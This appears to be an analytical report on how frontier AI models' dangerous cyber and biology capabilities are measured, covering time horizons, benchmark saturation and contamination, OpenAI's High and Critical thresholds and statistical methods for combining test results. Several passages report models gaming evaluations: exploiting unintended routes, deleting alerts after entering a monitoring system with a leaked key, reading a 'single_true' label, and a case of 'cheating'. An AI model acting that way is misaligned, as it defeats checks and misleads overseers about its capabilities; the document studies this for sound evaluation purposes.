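Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so an assessor can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which success falls to 80%. This length is the model's 80% time horizon. A common choice of curve is

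P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. Success is 80% when (t/h)<sup>k</sup> = 1/4, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, which on this curve would mean a 50% horizon of 64 minutes.

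AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether these results were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend.

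The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months. But the estimate fell by more than three months between November and February, so a few new models or a different choice of period can probably change it a lot.

Evaluators can also use a battery to measure how far one group of models trails another, by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. This method needs only results for both groups on the same tasks, not human completion times. AISI cautions that the narrower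 gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Why keep a limit that understates ability?

AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. The limit keeps results comparable, and without it models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons.

Because recent models gain more from large budgets, the capped trend may understate how fast a well-funded attacker's abilities are growing. But a model can also finish longer tasks under the limit by using fewer tokens for the same work, which is real progress but matters less to an attacker with plenty of money. The capped horizon is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one has reached a capability threshold.

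### Six long tasks and two ranges

The limit no longer holds down the newest models' scores enough. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the suite's six longest tasks, so the results set no clear upper bound on its time horizon. AISI also has few human completion times for these tasks.

Six tasks are too few even to confirm 80% reliability at that length. A model that solves only 61% of all possible tasks of eight to 12 hours would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Choosing different long tasks could noticeably lengthen or shorten the horizon.

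AISI did not calculate time horizons from its cyber ranges because it had only two. A curve through two ranges would depend heavily on the peculiarities of each. Results from one range also vary by chance. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs in one report, three of ten in another and two of ten in a third. Someone who saw only two of those reports might think the model's ability had changed.

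A single range can also go from too hard to too easy in one step. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete Zero Energy, but both Astra models completed it the first time they were tested on it, so later models can improve on that result only by being faster or cheaper.

### The changing OpenAI cyber range

OpenAI had more scenarios than AISI had ranges, but it kept changing them. OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025 and expanded it from two scenarios to five that August. It enlarged and reorganised the set in November, then added two scenarios in December to make 11. In February 2026, it added four more, including two about evading defences. In May, the table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had 13 scenarios, leaving out Printer Queue and Simple Privilege Escalation, which every model in the earlier tables had passed.

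The same model therefore has different pass rates in different reports. The last column below counts passes on nine scenarios that appear in every table from December to April and for which OpenAI reports no changes.

| Model | 11 scenarios, December 2025 | 15 scenarios, February to April 2026 | 13 scenarios, May 2026 | Nine stable scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8% | 60% | – | 8 |
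| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% | 53.3% | – | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 80% | 76.9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 73.3% | 69.2% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 93.3% | 92.3% | 9 |

On the same 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 81.8% in December on a different set of scenarios, so comparing that score with GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% in February could suggest that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

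Repairing a scenario improves the test, but earlier and later results may no longer be directly comparable, even if the scenario keeps its name. GPT-5.2-Codex had solved Leaked Token by an unintended route, so OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed. The February table shows the old pass beside the new failure, although the two models faced different versions. OpenAI also repaired HTTPS Oracle after GPT-5.3-Codex found a password in a logging service, which meant it didn't need to break the encryption.

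Missing results also make models harder to compare. OpenAI did not fully test GPT-5.2 Thinking on the four scenarios added in February and assumed that the model would fail them. OpenAI describes the resulting 47% pass rate as a lower bound.

The nine stable scenarios avoid these problems, but GPT-5.3-Codex and both later models passed all nine, so they can't show progress after February. GPT-5.5's lead comes from the scenarios OpenAI had added or repaired.

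By September 2026, the range was no longer among the cyber evaluations listed in GPT-6 Astra's system card. OpenAI says it retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, because they were saturated. The range was nearly saturated too, since GPT-5.5 had passed all but one of its scenarios.

### A steadier series of whole attacks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench shows that tests of whole attacks can reveal a trend across models. In March 2026, OpenAI reported an average success rate of 11% for GPT-5.4. In April, it reported 9% for the same model and 26% for GPT-5.5. Sol later averaged 27% to 28%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59%. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Sol each differ by only one or two points between reports, much less than the largest gains between models.

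This series works better for comparison partly because Irregular has changed its private scenarios little and reports average success. But there were only about 11 scenarios, and ten by September. The benchmark also could not show whether GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex was closer to succeeding, because both scored zero.

Irregular's component scores have not always been steadier than scores from end-to-end simulations. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 79% on single network tasks in December, but OpenAI reports that it scored 68% when the test was repeated in February. The battery is also fairly small, with 22 tasks across three domains.

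### How a battery wears out

ExploitBench is a component battery that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. It contains 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each flaw has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. A model gets credit for every checkpoint it reaches in any of five attempts, and full marks if it runs the attacker's code.

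OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reached the test's ceiling of 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, while Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test's contents or answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the specified flaw but got full marks by using another published flaw it remembered to run its code.

OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

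The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination, because the tests differ in other ways. The new version appears to count only attempts that run the attacker's code, with no credit for partial progress. Because 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, the new score must average several attempts, whereas the original combines the best results of five. Some of the new flaws may not even allow an attacker to run code, so a score of 100% may be impossible. OpenAI could better estimate the effect of contamination by scoring both versions the same way and matching old and new flaws for difficulty.

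The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable, but a fixed limit distorted it too. OpenAI says Sol's score was low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's original score and 3.4 times the higher one. The lower ratio may understate Astra's lead if looser limits would also have raised Astra's score.

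Biological batteries change as well. OpenAI's virology troubleshooting set had 350 questions in its system cards from December 2025 to May 2026, but 322 in the card for GPT-6 Astra. The human baseline also changed, from the median expert's score of 22.1% to an estimated 80th-percentile score of 31%. The same score could therefore be above the human baseline in one report and below it in another.

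### Running older models again

The most dependable remedy is to rerun an older model whenever the test changes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. By September, the set had grown to 226 challenges, and OpenAI reported 15% for Sol and 38% for Astra. Astra's success rate was four times Sol's July rate but only 2.5 times Sol's September rate. Sol's rate changed most on hard challenges, rising from 5% in July to 17% in Irregular's September report.

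AISI's expert-level tasks are another example. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% of them on average. In July, it reported 85% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Sol. Sol leads by 28 points using the April figure for GPT-5.5 and by ten using the July one. The July comparison is better because both models are more likely to have faced the same tasks in the same set-up.

Rerunning models costs more on a cyber range than on a task battery, and developers eventually withdraw old models. Assessors could use an open-weight model as a reference, because they can keep a copy and run it years later.

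### Linking old and new versions

Assessors can also keep some tasks when they replace the rest. School examiners use shared questions this way to put scores from different years on one scale. Suppose an old model solves 80% of version A and 50% of version B, and a new model solves 80% of version B. If each model took only the version current at its release, both would score 80%, and the scores would not show the new model's improvement.

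The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so the old model's odds on version B are a quarter of its odds on version A. If the same is true of the new model, its odds on version A would be 16 to 1, or a score of about 94%, compared with the old model's 80%.

With shared tasks, an assessor can make this adjustment without giving every model both versions. But the calculation assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally, which may be wrong if one is unusually good at a skill that version B emphasises. Shared tasks are also the oldest, so models are more likely to have seen them. If the new model has memorised them, the calculation will overestimate both the difficulty of version B and the model's capability.

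AISI's human completion times can also make old and new tasks comparable, because a new eight-hour task is on the same scale as an old one. The comparison is only as reliable as the timings, which are least certain for long tasks.

### Other ways to extend a series

Partial-progress scores help compare models when few reach the endpoint. On AISI's Doing Life range, neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 completed the attack, but OpenAI reports that Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 did so in one. This is weak evidence of a difference, but completion rates would have shown no difference. The steps in a count may differ greatly in difficulty, however, and ten steps on one range do not equal ten on another.

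Private tasks reduce contamination but don't prevent saturation. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. Its 262 problems come from 19 privately developed programs, so models should not have seen them in training. OpenAI found that Astra solved 88% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra's four-attempt score means the test was nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported it. The benchmark's effective size is also smaller than 262, because problems from the same program are likely to be similar. OpenAI calls the benchmark public, so later models may learn its contents.

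If assessors reported results at both a fixed and a generous budget instead of a single score, the fixed budget would show how models compare under the same limits, and the generous one would give a better idea of what each can do. AISI already does part of this by setting a low limit on its narrow tasks and a much higher one on its ranges. Using both budgets on the same tasks would be more informative, because the gap between the two scores would then come from the budget alone. When models succeed almost every time, assessors can still compare how many tokens they need. On SRE-Bench, for example, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

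## What should an assessor conclude when the two designs disagree?

When component and end-to-end results disagree, an assessor should find out why before believing either. The same pair of results can come from a model that lacks a dangerous capability or from a test that failed to elicit it. If there is no time to find the cause, the assessor cannot rule out that the model has the capability.

A model may do well on the component tasks but fail the end-to-end simulation, or do poorly on the components but complete the simulation. Either result can have several causes, but most of them leave different evidence.

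### When the parts succeed and the whole fails

The model may be unable to connect skills it has. The set-up may be too weak for a long run. The attack may contain an obstacle harder than anything in the battery. Or the model may be able to succeed sometimes but have been unlucky.

| Cause | Where the runs stop | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't connect the steps | At various points, often after it loses track of something it found | Starting the failed step from a clean position |
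| The set-up is too weak | At a limit on tokens, turns or time, or when the model gives up | A larger budget, a better scaffold or an instruction to continue |
| The whole attack is harder than its parts | At the same obstacle in run after run | A hint about that obstacle, or its removal |
| Chance | At various points, some of them near the endpoint | Nothing except more runs |

Hints can help show whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it planned poorly. OpenAI used them in Binary Exploitation, a scenario in its cyber range. The model has to notice that an internal server runs a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and exploit a weakness in it to take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the attack required, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. The earlier models could apparently do the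 rest of the work, so their failure without the addresses was at least partly technical.

Another scenario, Medium Command and Control, is close to an ideal test of whether models can combine skills. It combines two simpler scenarios. In Basic Command and Control, the model has to find out which communication channels a network allows. In Simple Privilege Escalation, it moves between machines with valid accounts and gains greater rights on one of them. But the combined scenario also requires the model to work through an intermediate machine with an unstable connection. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 Thinking each passed both simpler scenarios and failed the combined one in all 16 attempts.

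This looks like a failure to connect the steps, but there are two other possible explanations. First, one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, so the models may not have been reliable at either part. If a model succeeded 30% of the time at each part, and the parts were independent, it would complete both in 9% of attempts and fail all 16 about 22% of the time. Second, the combined scenario has an unstable connection, which neither simpler scenario has. Running the combined scenario with a stable connection would show how much the instability mattered, and publishing the success rates on the two parts would show how often models should fail simply because they have to succeed at both.

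Sometimes the component score is the misleading one. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. By reading the transcripts, OpenAI found that some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra had worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". If a model passes component tasks by using such clues, then fails a simulation of the whole attack that offers none, it will seem to have the skills but be unable to combine them. Reviewers therefore need to read the transcripts of the successful component runs as well as those of the failed attack.

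### When a part fails and the whole succeeds

If a model completes the whole attack in a simulation, the assessor needs to check promptly whether the demonstration is sound, because one sound demonstration can establish that the model has the dangerous capability.

| Cause | What a reviewer finds in the transcript | What a rerun would show |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | The model goes around the step that requires the failed skill | The success repeats until the assessor closes that route |
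| An unintended shortcut | The model exploits the test software or a mistake in the simulation | The success stops once the assessor repairs the fault, unless the model also has the intended skill |
| A component task that tests an unneeded skill | The attack never requires the skill, or requires an easier version | Both results repeat, whichever route the model takes |
| Chance | The model guesses correctly or meets unusually few problems | The success becomes rare, or the model starts passing the component task |

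The best check for a shortcut is to repair the fault and run the test again. OpenAI did this twice with GPT-5.3-Codex. After OpenAI repaired the logging flaw in HTTPS Oracle, the model found the intended weakness. In EDR Evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid defensive software, the model's early attempts set off too many alerts. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the hidden string. After OpenAI closed this route, the model tried similar tricks but never succeeded.

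An assessor could not have told from the first transcripts which success the model would repeat after the repair. OpenAI counts EDR Evasion as a failure, which is right if the purpose is to measure evasion. But OpenAI also calls both shortcuts realistic, since a real company might leave a key in a log. The failure may therefore understate what the model could do on a carelessly run network. METR faced a similar choice about how to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

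GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of a model that scored low on a component but succeeded end to end. It averaged only 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, but solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, including some with monitoring software that reacts to the model. Nine successes are too many to be luck. Either the scenarios don't require the kind of evasion that the tasks test, or the model finds routes that need less of it. The low evasion score may still matter against stronger defences, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

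GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster and less capable relative of GPT-5.5, failed Basic Command and Control but passed the medium version, which OpenAI describes as an expansion of the basic one. Chance is a better explanation for this result. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt at each scenario would produce this pattern about 15% of the time. GPT-5.5 Instant may also have found a route through the medium scenario that the basic one lacked. The number of successful attempts would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports only whether the model passed each scenario.

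### OpenAI's rule of three benchmarks

OpenAI wrote its rule for combining its cyber tests in December 2025. The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills. It paired each skill with a benchmark and listed what each benchmark leaves out. The table shows the pairs as OpenAI presented them in February 2026.

| Skill | Benchmark | Main limitation |
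|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced weaknesses | Professional capture-the-flag tasks | Isolated skills and attack paths planned in advance |
| Automating a whole attack towards a goal | Cyber range | No active defences, and less clutter than a real network |
| Working consistently, so that an attacker can operate at scale or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench | Only web applications |

Because of these limitations, OpenAI called excelling on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Failing one kept a model below the threshold, but if a model passed all three, OpenAI still had to judge the wider evidence.

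GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because OpenAI found it too inconsistent. The shortfall OpenAI explicitly reported was on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each and averaged the results, so occasional mistakes lowered the score. The range's best-of-16 scoring hides such mistakes. OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with attacks at scale.

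### What changed when a model passed

GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three benchmarks in February 2026. OpenAI still called the thresholds "necessary but not sufficient" and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. But it now described them as "canary thresholds", meaning early warnings, and decided that any model that met them all should get the safeguards for High because OpenAI could not rule that level out.

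The two statements are compatible because OpenAI treats a model as High if it passes every test, even though passing does not prove that the model is High. The December rule had left this case open because no model had yet passed all three tests. The distinction between being High and being treated as High is easily lost in public. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High, alongside the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence.

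The evidence for designating GPT-5.3-Codex High was weaker than the change from GPT-5.2-Codex's designation suggests. The newer model matched the older one on the capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. With 102 attempts each, that difference is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance. Irregular found the two models "materially similar", and neither solved any of its scenarios. It called the High designation a "conservative deployment posture". The clearest improvement was on OpenAI's own range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved several scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed to solve.

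A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used the same reasoning for a model with mixed results. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and the range, but OpenAI treated it as High because it still met each canary threshold. It did better on CyScenarioBench, solving five of 11 scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. The two end-to-end tests therefore ranked the models in opposite orders. Both models got the same safeguards under the precautionary rule, so OpenAI did not have to decide which was stronger.

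By July 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the cyber range among its tests for High, only CVE-Bench and a harder set of 63 capture-the-flag tasks. For Critical, it relied mainly on VulnLMP, in which a model searches real, widely used software for weaknesses and tries to turn them into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for days at a time and gained some control over protected programs, but did not produce a complete attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence of High capability and against Critical.

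OpenAI's reasoning about Sol rests on more than a failed test, because OpenAI identified where the model got stuck. Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into usable attacks. Still, VulnLMP is mainly evidence about the first of the two conditions for Critical, developing zero-day exploits. A model that can't write a new exploit for a browser might still carry out a novel attack on a company using stolen passwords and misconfigured servers. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every use of a model, and gave Sol stronger safeguards even though it placed the model below Critical.

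OpenAI took a precautionary approach to GPT-6 Astra before testing was complete. In August 2026, it said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical, and after further tests, it settled on that designation in September. By then it had retired both remaining tests for High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform the Critical cyber assessment from "additional informational assessments". Deciding in advance which tests count makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but an assessor still has to decide what to conclude when those tests disagree.

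### Is it right to require success on every test?

The best argument for the December rule is that each test covers a different part of the threshold. A model could excel at capture-the-flag tasks but be unable to plan an attack, or complete a tidy cyber range but be unable to find new weaknesses. If severe harm requires all three skills, a real lack of any one of them is a good reason to keep a model below High. Requiring all three also prevents one unusually easy test from triggering expensive safeguards.

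However, a model meets OpenAI's definition of High if it satisfies either of two conditions, while OpenAI's rule requires it to pass all three tests. OpenAI justifies this by noting that past attacks of either type required all three skills the tests measure. But the people behind those attacks had to supply every skill themselves. An attacker with a model may already be patient and well organised and lack only the ability to find new weaknesses. A model with that one skill could remove the bottleneck even if it performed badly on the range.

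The other problem is underelicitation. Suppose each test detects a model that has the dangerous capability 80% of the time, and wrongly flags a model that lacks it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the choice of rule for combining the results makes a large difference.

| Rule for treating a model as dangerous | Catches a model that has the capability | Wrongly flags a model that lacks it |
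|---|---|---|
| It passes all three tests | 51% | 0.1% |
| It passes at least two | 90% | 3% |
| It passes at least one | 99% | 27% |

Requiring success on every test nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the dangerous models. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that a model has the capability at 30% before testing. If the model then passes two tests and fails one, that probability rises to about 86%, but the rule still classifies the model as below the threshold.

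Real errors are often not independent. If the same poor scaffold causes a model to fail all three tests, every rule in the table catches only about 80% of dangerous models. Better elicitation would raise that figure, but a more lenient rule would not. The calculation also treats the three tests as measurements of one capability, whereas OpenAI designed them to measure different skills. If a skill is necessary, failing a well-run test of it should count for more than passing the other two tests.

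The rule therefore depends on knowing why the model failed the test. A failure should keep a model below the threshold if the assessor has ruled out the budget, the scaffold, an unfair obstacle and bad luck as causes. Without those checks, the cautious response is to treat the model as if it had passed. OpenAI's February decision was less cautious, because the company invoked uncertainty only after the model had met all three thresholds.

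Taking precautions whenever a model might have reached a threshold also has drawbacks. Assessors can seldom rule this out for a strong model, so a developer that always takes precautions may end up giving nearly every new model the same designation. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High partly because it performed about as well as GPT-5.4, although the tests used a higher reasoning effort than the deployed model would. Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the checks it added for GPT-6 Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

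### Other rules for mixed evidence

OpenAI does not require a model to pass every biology test before treating it as High. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and fell short on the questions about faulty protocols. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution, even though it suspected that two of the three tests the model passed were saturated. It added that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change this conclusion. Component scores were therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, but studies of people doing the work could later justify removing them.

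Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 when it judged the result of its planning trial too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Its 2026 scenario trials tested for a higher level of danger, so the critical failures in the resulting plans did not lead Anthropic to reconsider the earlier decision.

Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks avoids this kind of disagreement because it consists of separate challenges and has no test of a whole attack. The results are simpler to interpret, but assessors can't tell from them whether a model could find a way around a step it failed.

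The Frontier Model Forum's suggested order of testing has a related weakness, because a model that fails one bottleneck test never reaches the simulation. An assessor who follows the order strictly will therefore never find a model that fails a bottleneck test but succeeds in the simulation. Running a few simulations on models that narrowly failed a test would let the assessor check for such cases.

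### What happened with GPT-5.2-Codex?

GPT-5.2-Codex did well on Irregular's single tasks but solved none of its scenarios, probably because of both poor integration and a harder environment. Irregular observed that the model struggled to order and adapt techniques it already had. This supports poor integration as a cause, as do the results on Medium Command and Control. The model's passes on OpenAI's easier range support the harder environment as a cause. The model may also have lacked particular skills, as earlier models did on Binary Exploitation.

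Underelicitation is harder to exclude. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per single task and used compaction, but did not publish how success on the scenarios varied with the budget or where each run stopped. A similar model, GPT-5.3-Codex, provides indirect evidence. Irregular tested this model in a different scaffold with web search and, on the single tasks, restarted it when it gave up or asked for hints. It also solved no scenarios, so the older model's scaffold was probably not the only obstacle. Both models could still have needed a larger budget.

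Chance probably played a smaller part. OpenAI reports that a closely related model, GPT-5.2, solved one CyScenarioBench scenario, so GPT-5.2-Codex may also have been capable of an occasional success. But one success would not have meant it was reliable.

GPT-5.2-Codex's apparent advantage over GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's range is also doubtful. Their results differed only on Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex passed in an unintended way. Rerunning it on the repaired scenario would show whether it could also pass as intended.

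In the set-ups that OpenAI and Irregular used, GPT-5.2-Codex was good at many separate tasks and could complete some modest attacks but not harder ones. These results don't show whether OpenAI was right to keep the model below High. The failures on Irregular's scenarios can't have been decisive under OpenAI's approach, because GPT-5.3-Codex failed them too and received the High safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason was inconsistency, but the two models were only about three attempts apart on CVE-Bench.

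## How can a few end-to-end runs correct predictions from component scores?

A few end-to-end runs can show how far off predictions from component scores are on average, and an assessor can then correct the predictions for scenarios that nobody has run. The assessor has to write the predictions down before the runs, because once people know that GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of Irregular's scenarios, they can easily find a reason in its component scores.

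Each prediction is a probability that the model will succeed in a full run. An assessor might get it by multiplying step scores, as in the ten-step example, by fitting a curve to earlier models' results, or by asking experts. The predictions are calibrated if the model succeeds in about 30% of the runs to which the assessor gave a 30% chance, about 60% of those given 60%, and so on. Calibration also means comparing predictions with outcomes and adjusting the predictions.

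### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect score is 0, and an assessor who always predicts 50% gets 0.25. If the true chance of success is *p* and the assessor predicts *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)<sup>2</sup>

The first term comes from luck, and the assessor can't change it. The second is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the assessor does best by stating the probability they believe. The assessor also scores better by telling easy scenarios from hard ones. Suppose a model attempts ten scenarios once each and succeeds in three.

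| Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 60% for five, including the three successes, and 0% for the rest | 0.12 |
| 90% for the same five and 0% for the rest | 0.165 |

The first two sets of predictions are both calibrated, but the second is more useful. The third sorts the scenarios as well as the second but is overconfident. But ten outcomes are too few to rank the assessors. If the model had succeeded in one more of the five likelier scenarios, the third assessor would have scored 0.085 and beaten the second, who would have scored 0.10.

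### Subtracting the average error

Suppose an assessor has 40 scenarios but can afford to run only ten of them. Component scores predict an average success rate of 0.50 over all 40. For the ten scenarios that the assessor runs, the predictions average 0.55, but the model succeeds in only 7 of 20 runs (two per scenario), or 0.35. The predictions were 0.20 too high on average, so the assessor subtracts 0.20 from the average for the full set:

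0.50 + (0.35 − 0.55) = 0.30

This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with house prices. A model predicts prices everywhere from satellite images, and observed prices for some properties are used to correct its average error. Some versions average the predictions over only the unmeasured cases. Here those are the 30 scenarios that nobody ran, and the estimate would be 0.28.

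The sum above is the same as 0.35 + (0.50 − 0.55), which starts from the real outcomes and uses the predictions only to adjust for which scenarios were drawn. The ten scenarios were predicted to be slightly easier than the full set, so the estimate falls by five points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a refinement that multiplies this adjustment by a weight estimated from the data. If the predictions are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate stays near 0.35.

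The assessor has to draw the ten scenarios at random, because the correction assumes that their average error is about the same as that of the other 30. Suppose the predictions average 0.50, and are exactly right for 20 short scenarios but 0.40 too high for 20 long ones. The true success rate is then 0.30. If the assessor runs ten short scenarios because they are cheaper, the predictions will look perfect and the corrected estimate will still be 0.50.

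The uncertainty depends on how much the prediction error varies between scenarios, because the assessor can subtract a constant error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.16 to 0.44, counting only the uncertainty in the average error. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it runs from about 0.01 to 0.59.

Predictions can make the estimate less precise than the ten outcomes alone if the prediction errors vary more than the outcomes do. The weight protects against this, at least when there are enough data to estimate it. The next table assumes the best possible weight and shows how many scenarios an assessor would have to run without predictions to match the precision of ten scenarios with them.

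| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | Ten scenarios are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 25 |

Weak predictions therefore barely reduce the number of end-to-end runs needed. Merad and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with much more data. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels and 1,000 predictions were about as informative as 1,100 human labels, but at 0.1 the predictions made almost no difference. They also tested the method on 568 conversations that experts had marked as safe or risky. A language model acting as judge overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points. With only 100 expert labels to correct this error, the method's intervals still contained the true share about as often as they should.

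Merad and colleagues say the usual formula for the interval needs about 50 measured cases. For fewer, they recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, but any interval from ten runs will be rough. The assessor also shouldn't use the same ten runs both to build the predictor and to correct it, because the predictor would fit those runs too well, making its errors look too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show its effect in the housing data.

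### Counting a prediction as earlier runs

Another method suits repeated runs on a single range. Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they can test parts cheaply but can seldom test the whole system. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) reviews methods used at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the systems include nuclear weapons. One simulated example in the paper combines separate data on three components with 75 tests of the whole system, four of which failed. It uses Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior estimate as data arrive.

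In the simplest version, the assessor treats the component prediction as a set of earlier runs. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution represents uncertainty about a success rate after roughly *a* successes and *b* failures, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose component scores predict a success rate of 0.40 and the assessor gives that prediction the same weight as five runs. The assessor then starts with two successes and three failures, or Beta(2, 3). If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 real runs, the assessor adds three successes and seven failures to get Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 0.33.

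If the prediction is given the same weight as 50 runs, the prior is Beta(20, 30). The same ten runs update it to Beta(23, 37), which has a mean of 0.38.

| Weight of the 0.40 prediction | After 3 successes in 10 | 95% interval | After no successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 50 runs | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the danger of giving the prediction too much weight. An assessor who counts it as 50 runs would still expect the model to succeed a third of the time after watching it fail ten times in a row. Equally, if poor component scores predicted failure, an assessor who relied heavily on that prediction would give too little weight to several real successes.

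The weight given to a prediction should depend on how accurate earlier predictions were. A Beta(2, 3) distribution has a standard deviation of 0.20, so counting the prediction as five runs means assuming that such predictions typically miss the true success rate by about 20 percentage points. Counting it as 50 runs means assuming a typical miss of about seven points, since Beta(20, 30) has a standard deviation of 0.07. An assessor with no record of earlier predictions has little basis for the second assumption.

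This method also gives a sensible answer when every run ends the same way. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, notes that many modern systems never fail during testing, so engineers may need other information to estimate their failure rates. Assessors have the reverse problem when a model never completes a range, because its true success rate may still be above zero.

Failed runs can also correct the predictions for separate steps. Wilson and colleagues describe system tests that show which components worked and narrow down which one failed. Similarly, if a model stalls at step 12 of a range, the assessor learns how it did on the first 12 steps but nothing about the later ones.

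### How well have benchmarks predicted agents' results?

No published study appears to have used component scores to predict success on a cyber range or in a laboratory workflow before the runs took place. The closest studies predict results on other agent benchmarks, and most do so retrospectively.

The most encouraging result is from *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 short test questions to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks, three about software engineering and one about general tasks such as web research. To predict each model's score, it chose the questions and fitted the formula using only the other 13 models. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. The method also picked the better of two models about 84% of the time.

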